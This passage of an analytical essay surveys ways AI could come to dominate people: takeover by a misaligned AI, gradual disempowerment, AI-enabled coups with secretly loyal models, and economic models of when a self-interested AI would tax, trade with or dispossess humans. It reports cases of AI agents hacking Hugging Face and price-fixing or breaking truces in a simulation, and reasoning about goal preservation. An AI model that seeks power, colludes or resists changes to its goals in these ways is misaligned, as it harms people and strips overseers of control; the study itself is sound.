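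The distinction is sound, and it explains why a brilliant AI on an isolated computer might be harmless. It is less reassuring when an AI already has a bank account, a telephone and access to company software, as some agents now do. A capable AI might also get more tools by hacking or persuasion. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how people and AI will divide the work doesn't cover superintelligent AI, because they consider the usual idea of it incoherent. Their account therefore offers little reassurance to someone who thinks superintelligence is possible.

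An AI that won by this route would rule, perhaps through human figureheads, and people might be able to reverse its victory early on. The Aztecs once drove Cortés out of their capital. In Peru, the puppet emperor Manco Inca escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake his capital, and after a few decades Spanish control was complete. People would have a similar period to act, while the AI still relied on human helpers who could change sides.

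### Handing over control bit by bit

People could also lose control without any battle, and without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people in order to work. They think the second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people.

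States are the clearest example. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reasons to educate them and to avoid provoking them too much. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and they may refuse. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue, and ran the police and the army, every government could be in that position.

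Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems spread an ideology among themselves, that limit wouldn't apply, and the ideology could do much more harm to people before it died out.

People might hope that the state would protect them from the economy, or that public opinion would restrain the state. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each can also make the others worse:

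1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and those that refuse lose business to those that don't.
2. More income goes to the companies and less to workers.
3. The companies spend part of it on lobbying and on persuading the public to accept the change.
4. Governments allow more of it, and come to depend on taxes from AI profits instead of wages.
5. Citizens then have less influence over the rules, and companies can replace still more people.

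An obvious remedy is for the government to tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. This would keep people fed, but it would make them depend on the government for money, when governments have had to listen to citizens partly because they depended on citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would solve their economic problem by relying even more on the goodwill of the state.

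The milder outcome could be pleasant. Crime might fall, public services might improve and most people might be richer than today. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the worse version to cattle on an industrial farm, which rely on systems they can't understand or influence for food and shelter. At worst, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people might struggle to get necessities.

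Even the pleasant version of gradual disempowerment could be domination, since people would live on terms they couldn't change. Unlike in the conquest of Mexico, perhaps nobody would have chosen those terms. Each company and ministry would have made a reasonable decision to use a better tool. Alignment alone would struggle to prevent this, because each AI might have done exactly what it was told.

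Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in this story hardly resist. He argues that feedback in such scenarios always makes things worse, whereas real societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses change. People act on what they expect, so customers can ruin a healthy bank by believing it is about to fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or influence might organise against it long before it could do so. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity" and thinks the most serious disruptions may come from such reactions as well as from AI itself.

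This is a strong objection to the idea that the drift must continue. It doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička doesn't promise it would. A strike or a mutiny works only while the economy or the army still needs the people who take part. Competition between countries is another obstacle. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries hold back to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies may end up in the countries whose citizens have the least influence.

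A ban on letting AI govern would also be hard to write. A minister who asks an AI to compare two policies, draft the law and check how well it worked has delegated three tasks, and may have little left to decide. The gradual route is mostly made up of cases like this, so a ban would do little unless it specified which tasks people must keep.

On this route, people might keep every official position while AI systems made most of the real decisions. Early on, people could reverse this by law. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting what AI systems may own. They think people can still intervene, but that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Reversal would become much harder once no human officials knew how to do the work, even if no AI resisted.

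### When the owners take over

The people who own the AI might also be the ones who rule. Rudolf Laine made an economic case for this on the blog No Set Gauge, and Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, by Scott Alexander, summarises and answers it. Laine argues that a talented person with no money can still found a company today and overtake the rich. If AI does all the work, including the work of entrepreneurs, the rich can buy as much talent as they like, and being talented will count for little without money. Everybody's AI will also give about equally good investment advice, so all fortunes will grow at about the same rate and the people who start out richest will remain so.

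Laine and Luke Drago call a related problem the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that afflicts many countries rich in oil. Modern governments have invested in schools and tolerated a good deal of freedom partly because a strong economy needs educated people who can think for themselves. A government or company that gets its income from AI loses that reason to support schools and freedom. It might still treat people well, but only because it wanted to or because older institutions forced it to. Norway is a hopeful example because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its citizens have shared in the money.

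Alexander has doubts about the prediction that wealth will stay where it is. Superintelligent AI might change the world so much that today's property rights become meaningless. He also finds it "pretty likely" that governments will keep control and tax large fortunes. Voters who tolerate billionaires because the economy needs them may be less patient with immortal ones who contribute nothing. He isn't counting on a benevolent AI to level everyone's wealth, because companies and governments will each want AI to obey them.

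Such a tax wouldn't have to be enormous. If a fortune would otherwise grow as fast as the economy, an annual wealth tax at rate *τ* multiplies its share of the economy by (1 − *τ*) each year. At 2 per cent, the share halves in 34 years, and at 10 per cent, in under seven. This holds at any rate of economic growth, but somebody still has to collect the tax, and the legal rate makes no difference if the owners' AIs run the tax office and the police.

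Extreme inequality can also exist without the rich ruling everyone else. Alexander imagines the very rich living together on their own planet, while everyone else lives comfortably on other planets and never meets them. The rich wouldn't necessarily govern anyone in that world. Owning capital also doesn't guarantee power when technology changes fast. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocrats, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost much of their power to entrepreneurs.

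The owners would need force to turn ownership into rule, and AI could supply it. A coup normally needs soldiers to carry it out and officials to keep the country running afterwards, so it can fail if enough of them refuse. *AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could remove this obstacle. A head of government could fill the army and civil service with AIs loyal to one person. Somebody at an AI company could secretly train its models to obey them, and those models could then spread through the government. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan the coup or design weapons.

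The group would rule only if its AIs obeyed it. One participant in the discussion of the essay argued that a person who attempts such a coup probably makes it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power. The plotters have to trust the AI with force, and they can't easily use other people to keep it in check, because those people might stop the coup. But if the AIs took over a country and then gave it to the person who had asked for it, that would be fairly good evidence that they were aligned.

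People could prevent a coup by making sure that no single person commands the AIs in an army or a government, and by checking models for hidden loyalties. After a coup, this could be the hardest of the three routes to reverse. Dictators have so far had to worry about generals, bodyguards and crowds, and they eventually die. A regime with obedient AI soldiers would have little to fear from any of these groups, and its AIs could keep enforcing the founder's instructions after the founder's death.

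### From a national lead to national power

The first country to build AGI might try to rule other countries as well as its own people. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that it could gain a decisive military advantage without any godlike inventions. Its economy might grow by tens of per cent a year and leave the others far behind within a decade. Robot factories could then build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

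*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, is more doubtful. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how AGI would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. Stokes concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A country would have to use it for specific, valuable tasks that it can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and in some cases this may not work.

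Stokes names five mechanisms by which a country could gain or lose power, and each can fall short:

- **Economic growth and productive capacity.** Faster growth makes a country stronger relative to its rivals only if they don't copy the technology, and Davidson expects copying to be hard to stop.
- **Influence over the world's information.** A country whose AI answers everybody's questions could shape what they believe. Other governments can block it, as China blocks Google, or build their own.
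- **New military capabilities.** A weapon design has no effect until factories have built the weapon and the armed forces have learned to use it. Even then, the other side may have nuclear weapons.
- **Misalignment or loss of control.** Here AGI could cost its owner power instead of adding to it. The damage might also spread to the rival, which would then gain nothing from it.
- **Political effects.** Lost jobs and social unrest could weaken the leading country at home, though one that handled them well might come out ahead.

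Greater wealth does not always let one country control another. The US economy is roughly a thousand times larger than North Korea's, yet the United States has been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Situational Awareness argues that AI could remove this obstacle by making missile defence good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. The country with that defence could then dictate terms to the others. A rival that expected this would have a reason to act first, or to hide its weapons where interceptors could not stop them.

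Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, doubts that nuclear weapons are the right comparison. She expects AGI to add to the existing security landscape and to follow the path of earlier information technologies, which do not destroy anything directly. If so, other countries would have time to catch up or join forces against the leader. In the scenario of *Situational Awareness*, the leading government would rule, and other countries could stop it only before its new weapons were ready.

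## When a stronger AI would trade or tax instead of taking everything

An AI that nobody could stop would still have to decide how much to take. Vikings and feudal lords both preyed on people much weaker than themselves. Vikings raided coastal towns and sailed away, but a lord lived off the same serfs every year, so he had a reason to leave them enough grain to plant the next crop. Two economists have modelled when an AI would have a similar reason. Both assume that it wants more resources and gives no weight to human welfare, so it would show restraint only out of self-interest.

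### What it costs to get stronger

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) describes a "jungle" economy, in which the strong can take everything from the weak and nobody has to trade. Gans ranks people by strength, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. The AI starts at 0 with no resources. It can reach strength *s* at a cost *c*(*s*), for example by developing weapons or learning to persuade people, and can then take whatever weaker people own. It ends up with everything if each increase in strength brings in more than it costs.

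Suppose people own 100 units in equal shares, so each extra 0.01 of strength lets the AI take one more unit. If *c*(*s*) = 40*s*², going from 0.50 to 0.51 uses about 0.4 units, and even the last step to full strength uses only about 0.8. The AI therefore takes all 100 units and has 60 left after spending 40. If *c*(*s*) = 80*s*², every step uses twice as much, and beyond a strength of 0.625 each step uses more than it brings in. The AI therefore robs the weakest 62.5 per cent of people and stops. It spends 31.25 units and keeps 31.25, whereas going on to full strength would leave it with 20.

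The strongest 37.5 per cent are safe only because the cost of robbing them is high. In this example, the AI takes everything once that cost falls to 50*s*² or less, and an AI that is good at research might well lower it that far.

The AI also has to use resources it has already taken for each step. Gans points out that this works only if the first step requires no resources, perhaps because the AI can talk the weakest people out of their property or sell them something. If even a tiny amount of strength required 5 units of resources, an AI that owned nothing would first have to earn or borrow them.

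A paperclip maker also takes only what it can use. With existing methods, it can use metal but not wheat. In Gans's model, it can put θ units into research, which makes *r*(θ) units usable in total. It stops when another unit of research would make only one more unit usable. If *r*(θ) = 12√θ and there are 100 units, it uses 36 for research, turns another 36 into paperclips and leaves the remaining 28 alone. Better technology would again reduce the amount it leaves.

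This model assumes that people can't form alliances and that the AI loses nothing by using its strength once it has it. Both assumptions favour the AI. Real governments defend weak people as well as strong ones, which would make the AI's first steps much harder. But the model also assumes that the AI can't recruit allies, which is how Cortés got most of his army.

### Whether it would build a helper it couldn't control

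Gans then argues that the AI might not seek power even if power were easy to gain. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on separate AIs, each with a narrower goal, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. The paperclip maker would therefore have to switch on an AI that soon became stronger than itself and sought every resource it could get, including the paperclip maker's steel. People face the same problem when they build a superintelligent AI. A paperclip maker that understood the danger would not switch that AI on, because it would rather make some paperclips than none. It could still use research AIs, which gain no power of their own, and it would trade for its materials, so people would be no worse off than if it did not exist.

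Gans argues that giving the helper the goal of handing over whatever it seizes would not solve the problem, because the helper could never be sure its job was finished. It would keep itself running and keep gathering power in case it needed more, using resources that could have become paperclips.

Gans overstates the argument in a blog post introducing it, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), when he writes that the paperclip maker would have to be 100 per cent certain of staying in control. *AI and the paperclip problem*, a LessWrong response, points out that an AI that only wants more paperclips should be willing to gamble. Suppose it can make a billion paperclips in its factory, or a million billion if a helper conquers the world and stays loyal. The gamble is worthwhile if the chance of success is better than one in a million. The AI also can't leave the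 job to somebody else, since nobody else wants the universe full of paperclips.

The same response suggests that an AI could copy the code that describes its goal into its successor. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, explains why this might not work. He considers Gans's assumptions too strong and tries to make the argument without them. Suppose developers train an AI by rewarding it for making paperclips, and it comes to value bending metal because that earned the rewards. It then trains a smarter AI with the same reward code. The new AI discovers that casting clips from molten metal is faster, and comes to value casting. Paperclip production rises, but the first AI now has a stronger rival for its metal. Copying the reward code didn't copy the first AI's real goal, which is spread across billions of parameters that are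 very hard to interpret.

Salib thinks other kinds of self-improvement carry similar risks. Exact copies of an AI would have the same goal, but they would compete with each other if that goal were to maximise the metal that "I" bend. An AI that retrains itself might lose its goals, and Salib doubts it could reverse the change, because the new version would want to keep its new goals. Faster hardware is safer, but he notes that getting it might require something as conspicuous as a chip factory. An AI with money could rent more computers instead, though.

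An AI would still improve itself if it failed to see the danger or had learned to pass on its goals reliably. Salib expects AIs to recognise the danger early and to solve the problem of passing on goals last. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". So far, though, developers decide when to train a new model. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, regardless of how this affects the next Claude's goals.

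By this argument, an AI has good reason to be careful about redesigning itself, but much less reason to avoid hacking, earning money or recruiting people, none of which requires a new AI with new goals. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without first building a specialized hacking AI. Gans accepts that if a single AI can learn to gain power and still keep its original goal, his reassuring conclusion fails and the AI may take everything. He leaves open whether such an AI is possible.

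### Punishment, escape and patience

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers a harder case, an AI strong enough to control any helper it creates. The AI wants zinc for its paperclips and can either buy it from the people who own it or steal it. Thompson starts with people in a fairly strong position, then weakens their position step by step.

At first, governments can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The threat works only if people would carry it out. Suppose the AI wants zinc, and stealing it would mean a loss of 50 units for people. If they would lose only 20 units by punishing the AI, they would punish it, so the AI buys the zinc. If they would lose 80, they would tolerate the theft, so the AI steals. Legal rights for AIs might strengthen the threat, because an AI that owns property has something to lose.

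Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. If the local AI steals everything, it gets a lot this year and little afterwards. It may therefore prefer to "skim", taking as much as it can without driving people away. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

This protection depends on at least one rival taking less, but rivals can agree not to compete. In the vending simulation, Claude Opus 5 both fixed prices and broke truces, so the limited evidence is mixed. People who leave also have to leave behind immovable resources, such as a zinc mine.

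If a single AI rules everywhere, or the rivals collude, people can't escape. But they have little reason to build a new smelter if they expect to lose everything it makes. Thompson applies an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in the country's output, because a richer country pays more tax. An AI in that position would tax people instead of robbing them if

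δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

*S* is what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything. *s* (which no longer means strength) is what it gets in each later year from people who have lost everything and produce little. *T* is what it gets every year by taxing. δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values a unit next year compared with a unit now. The right-hand side is what the AI gives up this year by taxing, and the left-hand side is the later loss it avoids. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals will skim.

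If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so δ must be at least 2/3. The totals in the table include all future income, with each later year discounted by a further factor of δ.

| δ | Total value of taxing | Total value of taking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 |
| 2/3 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 |

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But δ also depends on the AI's situation. If it cares equally about every year but sees a 40 per cent chance each year that a rival or a rebellion will overthrow it, then next year's tax is worth 0.6 of this year's, and it takes everything now. An AI may therefore be much less dangerous if it expects to stay in power.

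Fast growth can have the same effect. If the AI can use its own factories to grow what it seizes by more than 50 per cent a year, a unit it takes now is worth more to it than 1.5 units taken next year. δ is then below 2/3, so the AI takes everything unless human output is also growing quickly. The rapid growth that would help an AI outgrow its rivals would therefore weaken its reason to spare people's property.

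Thompson's last case is an AI that gets only one chance to take from people, perhaps because several AIs have a weak hold on the same territory. People move first, and they produce only enough zinc for their own needs. Since there is little to steal, an AI that wants more has to pay people in advance to produce it. It will pay if β ≥ *I*/*E*, where *E* is what the trade is worth to it, *I* is what it could get by ignoring people and looking elsewhere, and β is how much it values zinc received later relative to zinc received now. If the trade is worth 50 and looking elsewhere is worth 40, β must be at least 0.8. A less patient AI looks elsewhere, and people stay poor. Thompson adapts this model from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule.

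Thompson describes people as worse off in each successive case, but the model's payoffs don't quite fit that description. People who get paid in advance do better than people who pay tax to a lone ruler, because the ruler's subjects have no choices in the model, whereas people facing a one-time raider can decide how much to produce. In reality, subjects can also work less, and a raider might force people to work.

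Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival, and the AI is short-sighted. He therefore warns against building AIs to care only about the near future. Other researchers have suggested building such AIs because they should have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Both sides may be right, because a short-sighted AI is less likely to spend years working its way into power, but if it gets there, it has less reason to leave anything for later.

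### What comparative advantage promises

Taxing people makes sense only if they produce something the AI wants. Thompson expects they will because of comparative advantage, even if the AI is better at everything. You have a comparative advantage in a task if you give up less than others do by doing it. An AI might be better than any human at making zinc, but if its time is far more valuable spent designing spacecraft, it gains by leaving the zinc to people.

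Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries:

| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the time each needs to make 10 hot dogs, Freedonia could make 22.5 buns and Sylvania only 15, so Sylvania has a comparative advantage in hot dogs. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries still get 30 of each, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

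The principle doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gain. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog makes both countries better off, but near 1.5 Sylvania gains almost nothing. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* defends the principle but grants this point. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, also optimistic, argues that AI won't displace people the way machines displaced horses, because people differ enough from AI to specialise and trade with it. But it also accepts that higher wages aren't guaranteed.

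There may not even be a task that only people do. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AGI can do all work if it has enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. The paper separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as arts and crafts. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could never keep up with demand. People can still help with it, but a large enough trading partner makes both goods and sets the price of each.

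A worker in Restrepo's model earns at most what it would cost to run an AI that does the same job. That can still be a good wage, and he expects average wages to be higher than before AGI. But labour's share of all income falls towards zero. On the estimates he uses, a human brain does up to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so ten billion people do up to 10²⁸, while the world's computers might eventually do 10⁵⁴. A ruler with that much computing power would get almost nothing from taxing people, compared with its other income.

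Restrepo's model has no fixed supply of land. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows how much this matters. In his simplest model with land,

output = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, including AI, *K* is machines and buildings, and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1. A wage equals what one more worker adds to output. Take exponents of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If AI makes labour and machines 100 times as plentiful while land stays fixed, wages fall by 60 per cent, unless technology becomes about 2.5 times as productive.

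Barnett thinks that technology might improve fast enough to raise wages for many years, but not forever. At even 1 per cent a year, productivity would grow by a factor of about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, which he considers physically implausible. Before the industrial revolution, wages tended to fall until people could barely live on them, but no further, because hunger then shrank the population. AGI would remove that floor, because if an AI needs less energy than a person, it could keep working for less than the price of the person's food. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He adds that people might still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

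The economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, also accepts that AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until other people can't afford food. He expects governments to prevent this by limiting AI's energy use or taxing the owners. That is reasonable to expect while governments are in charge, but not if an AI has become too strong for any government to restrain.

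### When the land is worth more than the people on it

The argument from comparative advantage also assumes that people can refuse to trade and keep what they have. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that horses never had this option, and that a conqueror's subjects don't have it either. A dictator who had conquered Portugal would still want the Portuguese to make whatever they were relatively good at, but could force them to make it without paying them.

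A conqueror can also take the land and do without the people. Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage never guaranteed that Europeans would gain by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because the land may have been worth more than its inhabitants' labour. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* replies that such trade would have made Europeans richer, but accepts that taking the land may have made them richer still. An AI would face the same choice over the Earth's land and sunlight. The Earth catches so little of the Sun's light that an AI that had the rest would lose very little by leaving it alone. Yudkowsky compares this to Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of a $170 billion fortune. The sum is trivial to Arnault, but he still can't be expected to give it away for no reason.

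Thompson's condition can show how much this matters. He assumes that *s*, the AI's later income after taking everything, is small because discouraged people produce little. But an AI that has seized the farms could cover them with solar panels and data centres. If these earn *R* units a year, *R* replaces *s*:

δ(*S* − *R*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* still at 100 and *T* at 40, an *R* of 10 again requires δ to be at least 2/3, and an *R* of 30 requires about 0.86. Once *R* reaches 40, no amount of patience is enough, because the AI earns as much from the land without people as from taxing them. Payment in advance fails for the same reason. People who produce only for themselves still need land, and an AI that would earn more by using that land itself has no reason to pay them or to leave them where they are.

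Restraint therefore has a fourth condition, that people must be worth more to the AI than the resources that keep them alive. Thompson assumes this in the ranking of payoffs but doesn't list it. The condition is closely related to Barnett's question about wages. If a worker's output is worth less than the land and energy needed to feed that worker, market wages fall below subsistence, and a ruler who cares only about income gains by using the land for something else. Barnett's guesses therefore also roughly indicate how long such a ruler's self-interest alone might protect people.

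This condition probably holds in the early years, when an AI still needs people to run mines, repair power lines and build robots. It becomes less likely to hold as machines take over those jobs. If human output eventually becomes worthless to the AI, it will have no reason to spare people in order to tax them or trade with them.

### Living under a self-interested ruler

Even if an AI gains more by taxing people than by taking everything, the tax could be very high. Suppose people would produce 100 units if untaxed, and each percentage point of tax reduces their output by one unit. The AI would collect the most by taxing them at 50 per cent. People would then produce 50 units and keep 25, a quarter of what they would have had without the tax. The AI would spend more on them only if it expected to get the money back.

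Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education to the extent that these made them more productive, and would avoid cruelty that reduced their output. This gives healthy workers some protection. Thompson doesn't discuss people who are too old or ill to work, but by this logic the AI would have no reason to keep them alive unless neglecting them made the others work less.

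He also suggests that the AI might promise a fixed tax rate, or a fair hearing before it took anything, so that people would feel safe enough to invest. Some kings who made such promises faced parliaments or barons who could punish them for breaking their word. An AI too strong for anyone to punish would keep its promise only while that was profitable.

Thompson calls such an AI a "rational autocrat", and its rule could reasonably be called domination. People might be healthy, busy and even fairly prosperous, but they couldn't remove the ruler, refuse the tax or choose what it paid for. If better robots later made their work less valuable, the AI could cut what it spent on them, and they couldn't stop it.

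## What people can bargain with once AI no longer needs them

A ruler like the one in Thompson's model spares people because they produce something it wants. As machines take over their work, people have less to offer or withhold. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models how long bargaining could still protect them.

The paper tests the common hope that people and AI will always need each other, so both will keep gaining from the relationship. Biologists call this kind of relationship mutualism, and bees and flowers are an example.

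### What a bargain guarantees

Mohseni compares people's position with their lives before AI, because the hope is that AI will make them better off. Bargaining theory guarantees each side only its disagreement point, or what it gets if bargaining fails, which can be much worse than what it had before the two sides met. A shopkeeper who pays protection money to a gang does better than one whose shop burns down, but worse than if the gang had never come to town.

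Suppose people had 40 units of income before AI, and that people and AI can now produce 100 units together. Without a deal, the AI makes 50 units alone and outbids people for so much land and energy that people are left with 10. A deal therefore adds 40 units. If the two sides share that gain equally, people get 30 and the AI gets 70. Both sides prefer this to no deal, and nobody has fought, but people have a quarter less income than they had before AI.

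### The model

In the model, people get a share *h* of all resources and the AI gets the rest. The AI's output, measured by whatever its goal is, is

- κ(1 − *h*) if people get at least a share *m*, which is enough to keep them productive
- κθ(1 − *h*) if they get less

Here the AI's capability, κ, is how much it can produce from each unit of resources. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without any human contribution, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).

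Two more quantities describe what might restrain the AI. γ is the loss people could inflict on the AI if bargaining failed, for example by cutting its power lines, as a fraction of its full output. α is the weight the AI gives to people's welfare, and 1 − α is the weight it gives to its own goal.

Human welfare is 1 − e^(−*sh*), where *h* is the share of resources people hold and *s* is how productive those resources are in human hands. Each extra unit of resources therefore helps people less than the one before. Before AI, people held everything and *s* was 1, so baseline welfare *b* was about 0.632. The share that keeps people as well off as they were before AI is *x*. If AI makes resources in human hands ten times as productive, *x* is one tenth.

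### When exchange is enough

An AI with no care for people, and nothing to fear from them, gives them resources only to keep their help. With their help it produces κ(1 − *h*), and without it κθ, so it won't give up a share of 1 − θ or more. People gain only if their share is larger than *x*. Both sides can therefore gain only if

θ < 1 − (the larger of *m* and *x*)

Suppose *x* is 0.1 and *m* is 0.05, so θ has to be below 0.9. An AI with θ = 0.8 makes 0.8κ alone. If it gives people 15 per cent of resources and they work for it, it keeps 0.85κ, and they are better off than before AI. An AI with θ = 0.95 makes 0.95κ alone. Giving people even the 10 per cent needed to restore their old welfare would leave it with 0.9κ, so it refuses.

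Capability, κ, drops out of this condition because it multiplies the AI's payoff from both options. A vastly more capable AI has just as much reason to pay people as a less capable one if both still need them for a fifth of their output. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking both how capable AI is and how much of the labour, chips and electricity it needs still depends on people.

Even when a deal could benefit both sides, the one they reach may leave people worse off. An AI that is more patient or can act faster may have most of the bargaining power. If it has all of it, it pays people only the larger of what keeps them productive (*m*) and what they would get by refusing. In the example, *m* gives people a welfare of 0.39. If they would have less without a deal, they end up 38 per cent below their old level, even though the AI might be unable to produce anything without them.

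Mohseni also describes a hypothetical transition in which people need a third of all resources. Exchange stops benefiting them when θ reaches about 0.34 because the AI's bargaining power has grown, even though deals that would benefit both sides exist until θ reaches 0.67.

If AIs competed for people's help, they could bid people's share of resources up to 1 − θ, the full value of that help. But at θ = 0.99 this is 1 per cent, a tenth of what people need in the example.

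The ability to do damage also raises the most the AI will give up, from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. If the AI no longer needs people at all, they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of its output to get the tenth they need. Suppose they could destroy 50 units by attacking data centres and cables. That is half the output of an AI with a κ of 100, but only 5 per cent if κ is 1,000, which is too little for the threat to work.

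Mohseni assumes that the damage people can do won't keep pace with the AI's capability. This is plausible but not certain, since an AI with a larger economy also has more power stations and cables to protect. Either way, Mohseni wouldn't call this mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people didn't exist.

### How much an AI would have to care

Once an AI neither needs people nor fears them, only care can keep them as well off as before. Giving people the share *x* costs the AI κ*x* of its own output and raises their welfare from nothing to *b*. The AI gains by this only if the second effect, weighted by α, outweighs the first, weighted by 1 − α. Its care must therefore be at least

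α = κ*x* / (κ*x* + *b*)

This is a lower bound that holds however the two sides bargain. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it needs somewhat more care. With *x* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.632:

| Capability κ | Lower bound on care | Care needed if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

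These figures depend on the units, because α compares the AI's output with human welfare and the two have no common scale. If you counted paperclips in boxes of a hundred, κ would fall from 100 to 1, and the lower bound for the same AI would drop from 0.94 to 0.14. So a bound of 0.94 doesn't mean that an AI has to be "94 per cent aligned".

Whatever the units, the care required approaches 1 as κ grows, provided that *x* doesn't shrink just as fast and the AI's goal is insatiable. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values, and about 42 per cent of them required an α of at least 0.9. None of them did when Mohseni changed the model so that greater capability no longer made extra resources more valuable to the AI. The percentages reflect the ranges that Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities, but the difference between them shows how much the result depends on insatiable goals.

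Training could also teach the AI to value a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are, instead of welfare itself. If only half of the stand-in's value responds to real welfare, an α of 0.94 has the same effect as an α of 0.89 would if the AI valued welfare itself.

### Who has the leverage

So far the model has treated humanity as one party. Suppose instead that an AI needs a mineral that any of ten identical towns can supply. Each town would rather sell cheaply than lose the sale to another town, so they undercut each other until the winner is no better off than it would have been without a deal. This happens even if the AI can't produce anything without the mineral. Only somebody who controls an input that the AI can't buy elsewhere has leverage over it. The ten towns could get a good price if they agreed to sell together, as workers do through a trade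 union.

Computing hardware is an obvious input of this kind, and some researchers have proposed controlling chips and data centres to govern AI. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls the hardware. With κ at 100, this group stays better off than before AI until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about it at all. For everyone else to be better off, the AI needs an α of 0.81 when θ is only 0.5, and 0.96 when θ is 0.9.

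Much of that gap comes from assuming that everybody else has less bargaining power and more to lose if talks fail. If everybody else had the small group's bargaining power and risks, they would need no care at θ = 0.5. The assumption is reasonable for people the AI can easily substitute for one another. Controls on chips may therefore give some people power over AI without protecting the rest, who would depend on how the people with the chips chose to treat them.

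### Wages when AI can do every job

Economists reach a similar result by studying wages. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into tasks that need different amounts of computing power to automate. They find that wages first rise with automation and then fall, and can fall before machines can do every task.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that people spend the same amount on every task and that each machine does exactly one worker's work in an automated task. Wages are 1 before any automation.

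| Tasks automated | Wage with 10 machines per worker | Wage with 100 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Automation at first makes workers more valuable, because machines produce a lot and only people can do the remaining tasks. As it spreads, workers crowd into fewer tasks, until they are no longer scarcer than machines relative to the tasks left for each. With 10 machines per worker, this happens when about 91 per cent of tasks are automated, and from then on a worker earns only what a machine earns.

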